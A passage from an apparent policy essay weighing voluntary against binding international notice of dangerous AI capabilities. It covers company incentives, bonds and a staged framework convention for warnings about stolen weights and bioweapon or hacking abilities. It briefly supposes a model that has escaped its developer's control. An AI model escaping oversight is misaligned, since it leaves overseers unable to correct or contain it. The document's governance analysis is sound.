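The same example also supports the case against a voluntary system. After the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, OpenAI could guess what might follow a refusal. Kenya and Chile have no such influence over the company. A voluntary system may therefore work well for governments powerful enough to deter refusal and badly for all others.

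Mengesha's account of incentives also explains why companies would resist stating in advance exactly what they would do. Vague commitments preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Mengesha suggests ways to make promises more credible without a full mandate. A company could post a bond and forfeit it if it didn't act when the trigger it had declared occurred, or a good plan could earn it lighter regulation or eligibility for public contracts. These measures still need a public authority willing to take the bond or grant the benefits.

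The payoff example suggests that voluntary notice should work when the sender benefits from the receiver's preparations, as with a model that could help terrorists make a virus or one that has escaped its developer's control, and is most likely to fail when an ability is most valuable to its owner while others are unprepared. For example, if a government warns other countries about a model that can break into foreign networks, its intelligence agency can no longer use the flaws they repair. A binding duty is most necessary for this kind of ability, but governments would also be most determined to exempt it.

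A mandate could be introduced in stages. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by the researchers José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas for a framework convention, a treaty that starts with general obligations and adds detailed ones later through separate protocols. The UN's climate convention works this way. For AI, the first text could require each country to name a contact point, acknowledge a warning within a day, and pass on any notice of stolen weights or a model outside its developer's control. Most governments would want to receive such messages. Reports of biological capabilities could follow in a protocol once the institutes had agreed on a test, and reports of hacking capabilities could come last. Villalobos and Maas recommend listing the planned protocols at the outset, with dates for negotiating them, because a convention on a subject this broad could otherwise remain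 too general to require much.
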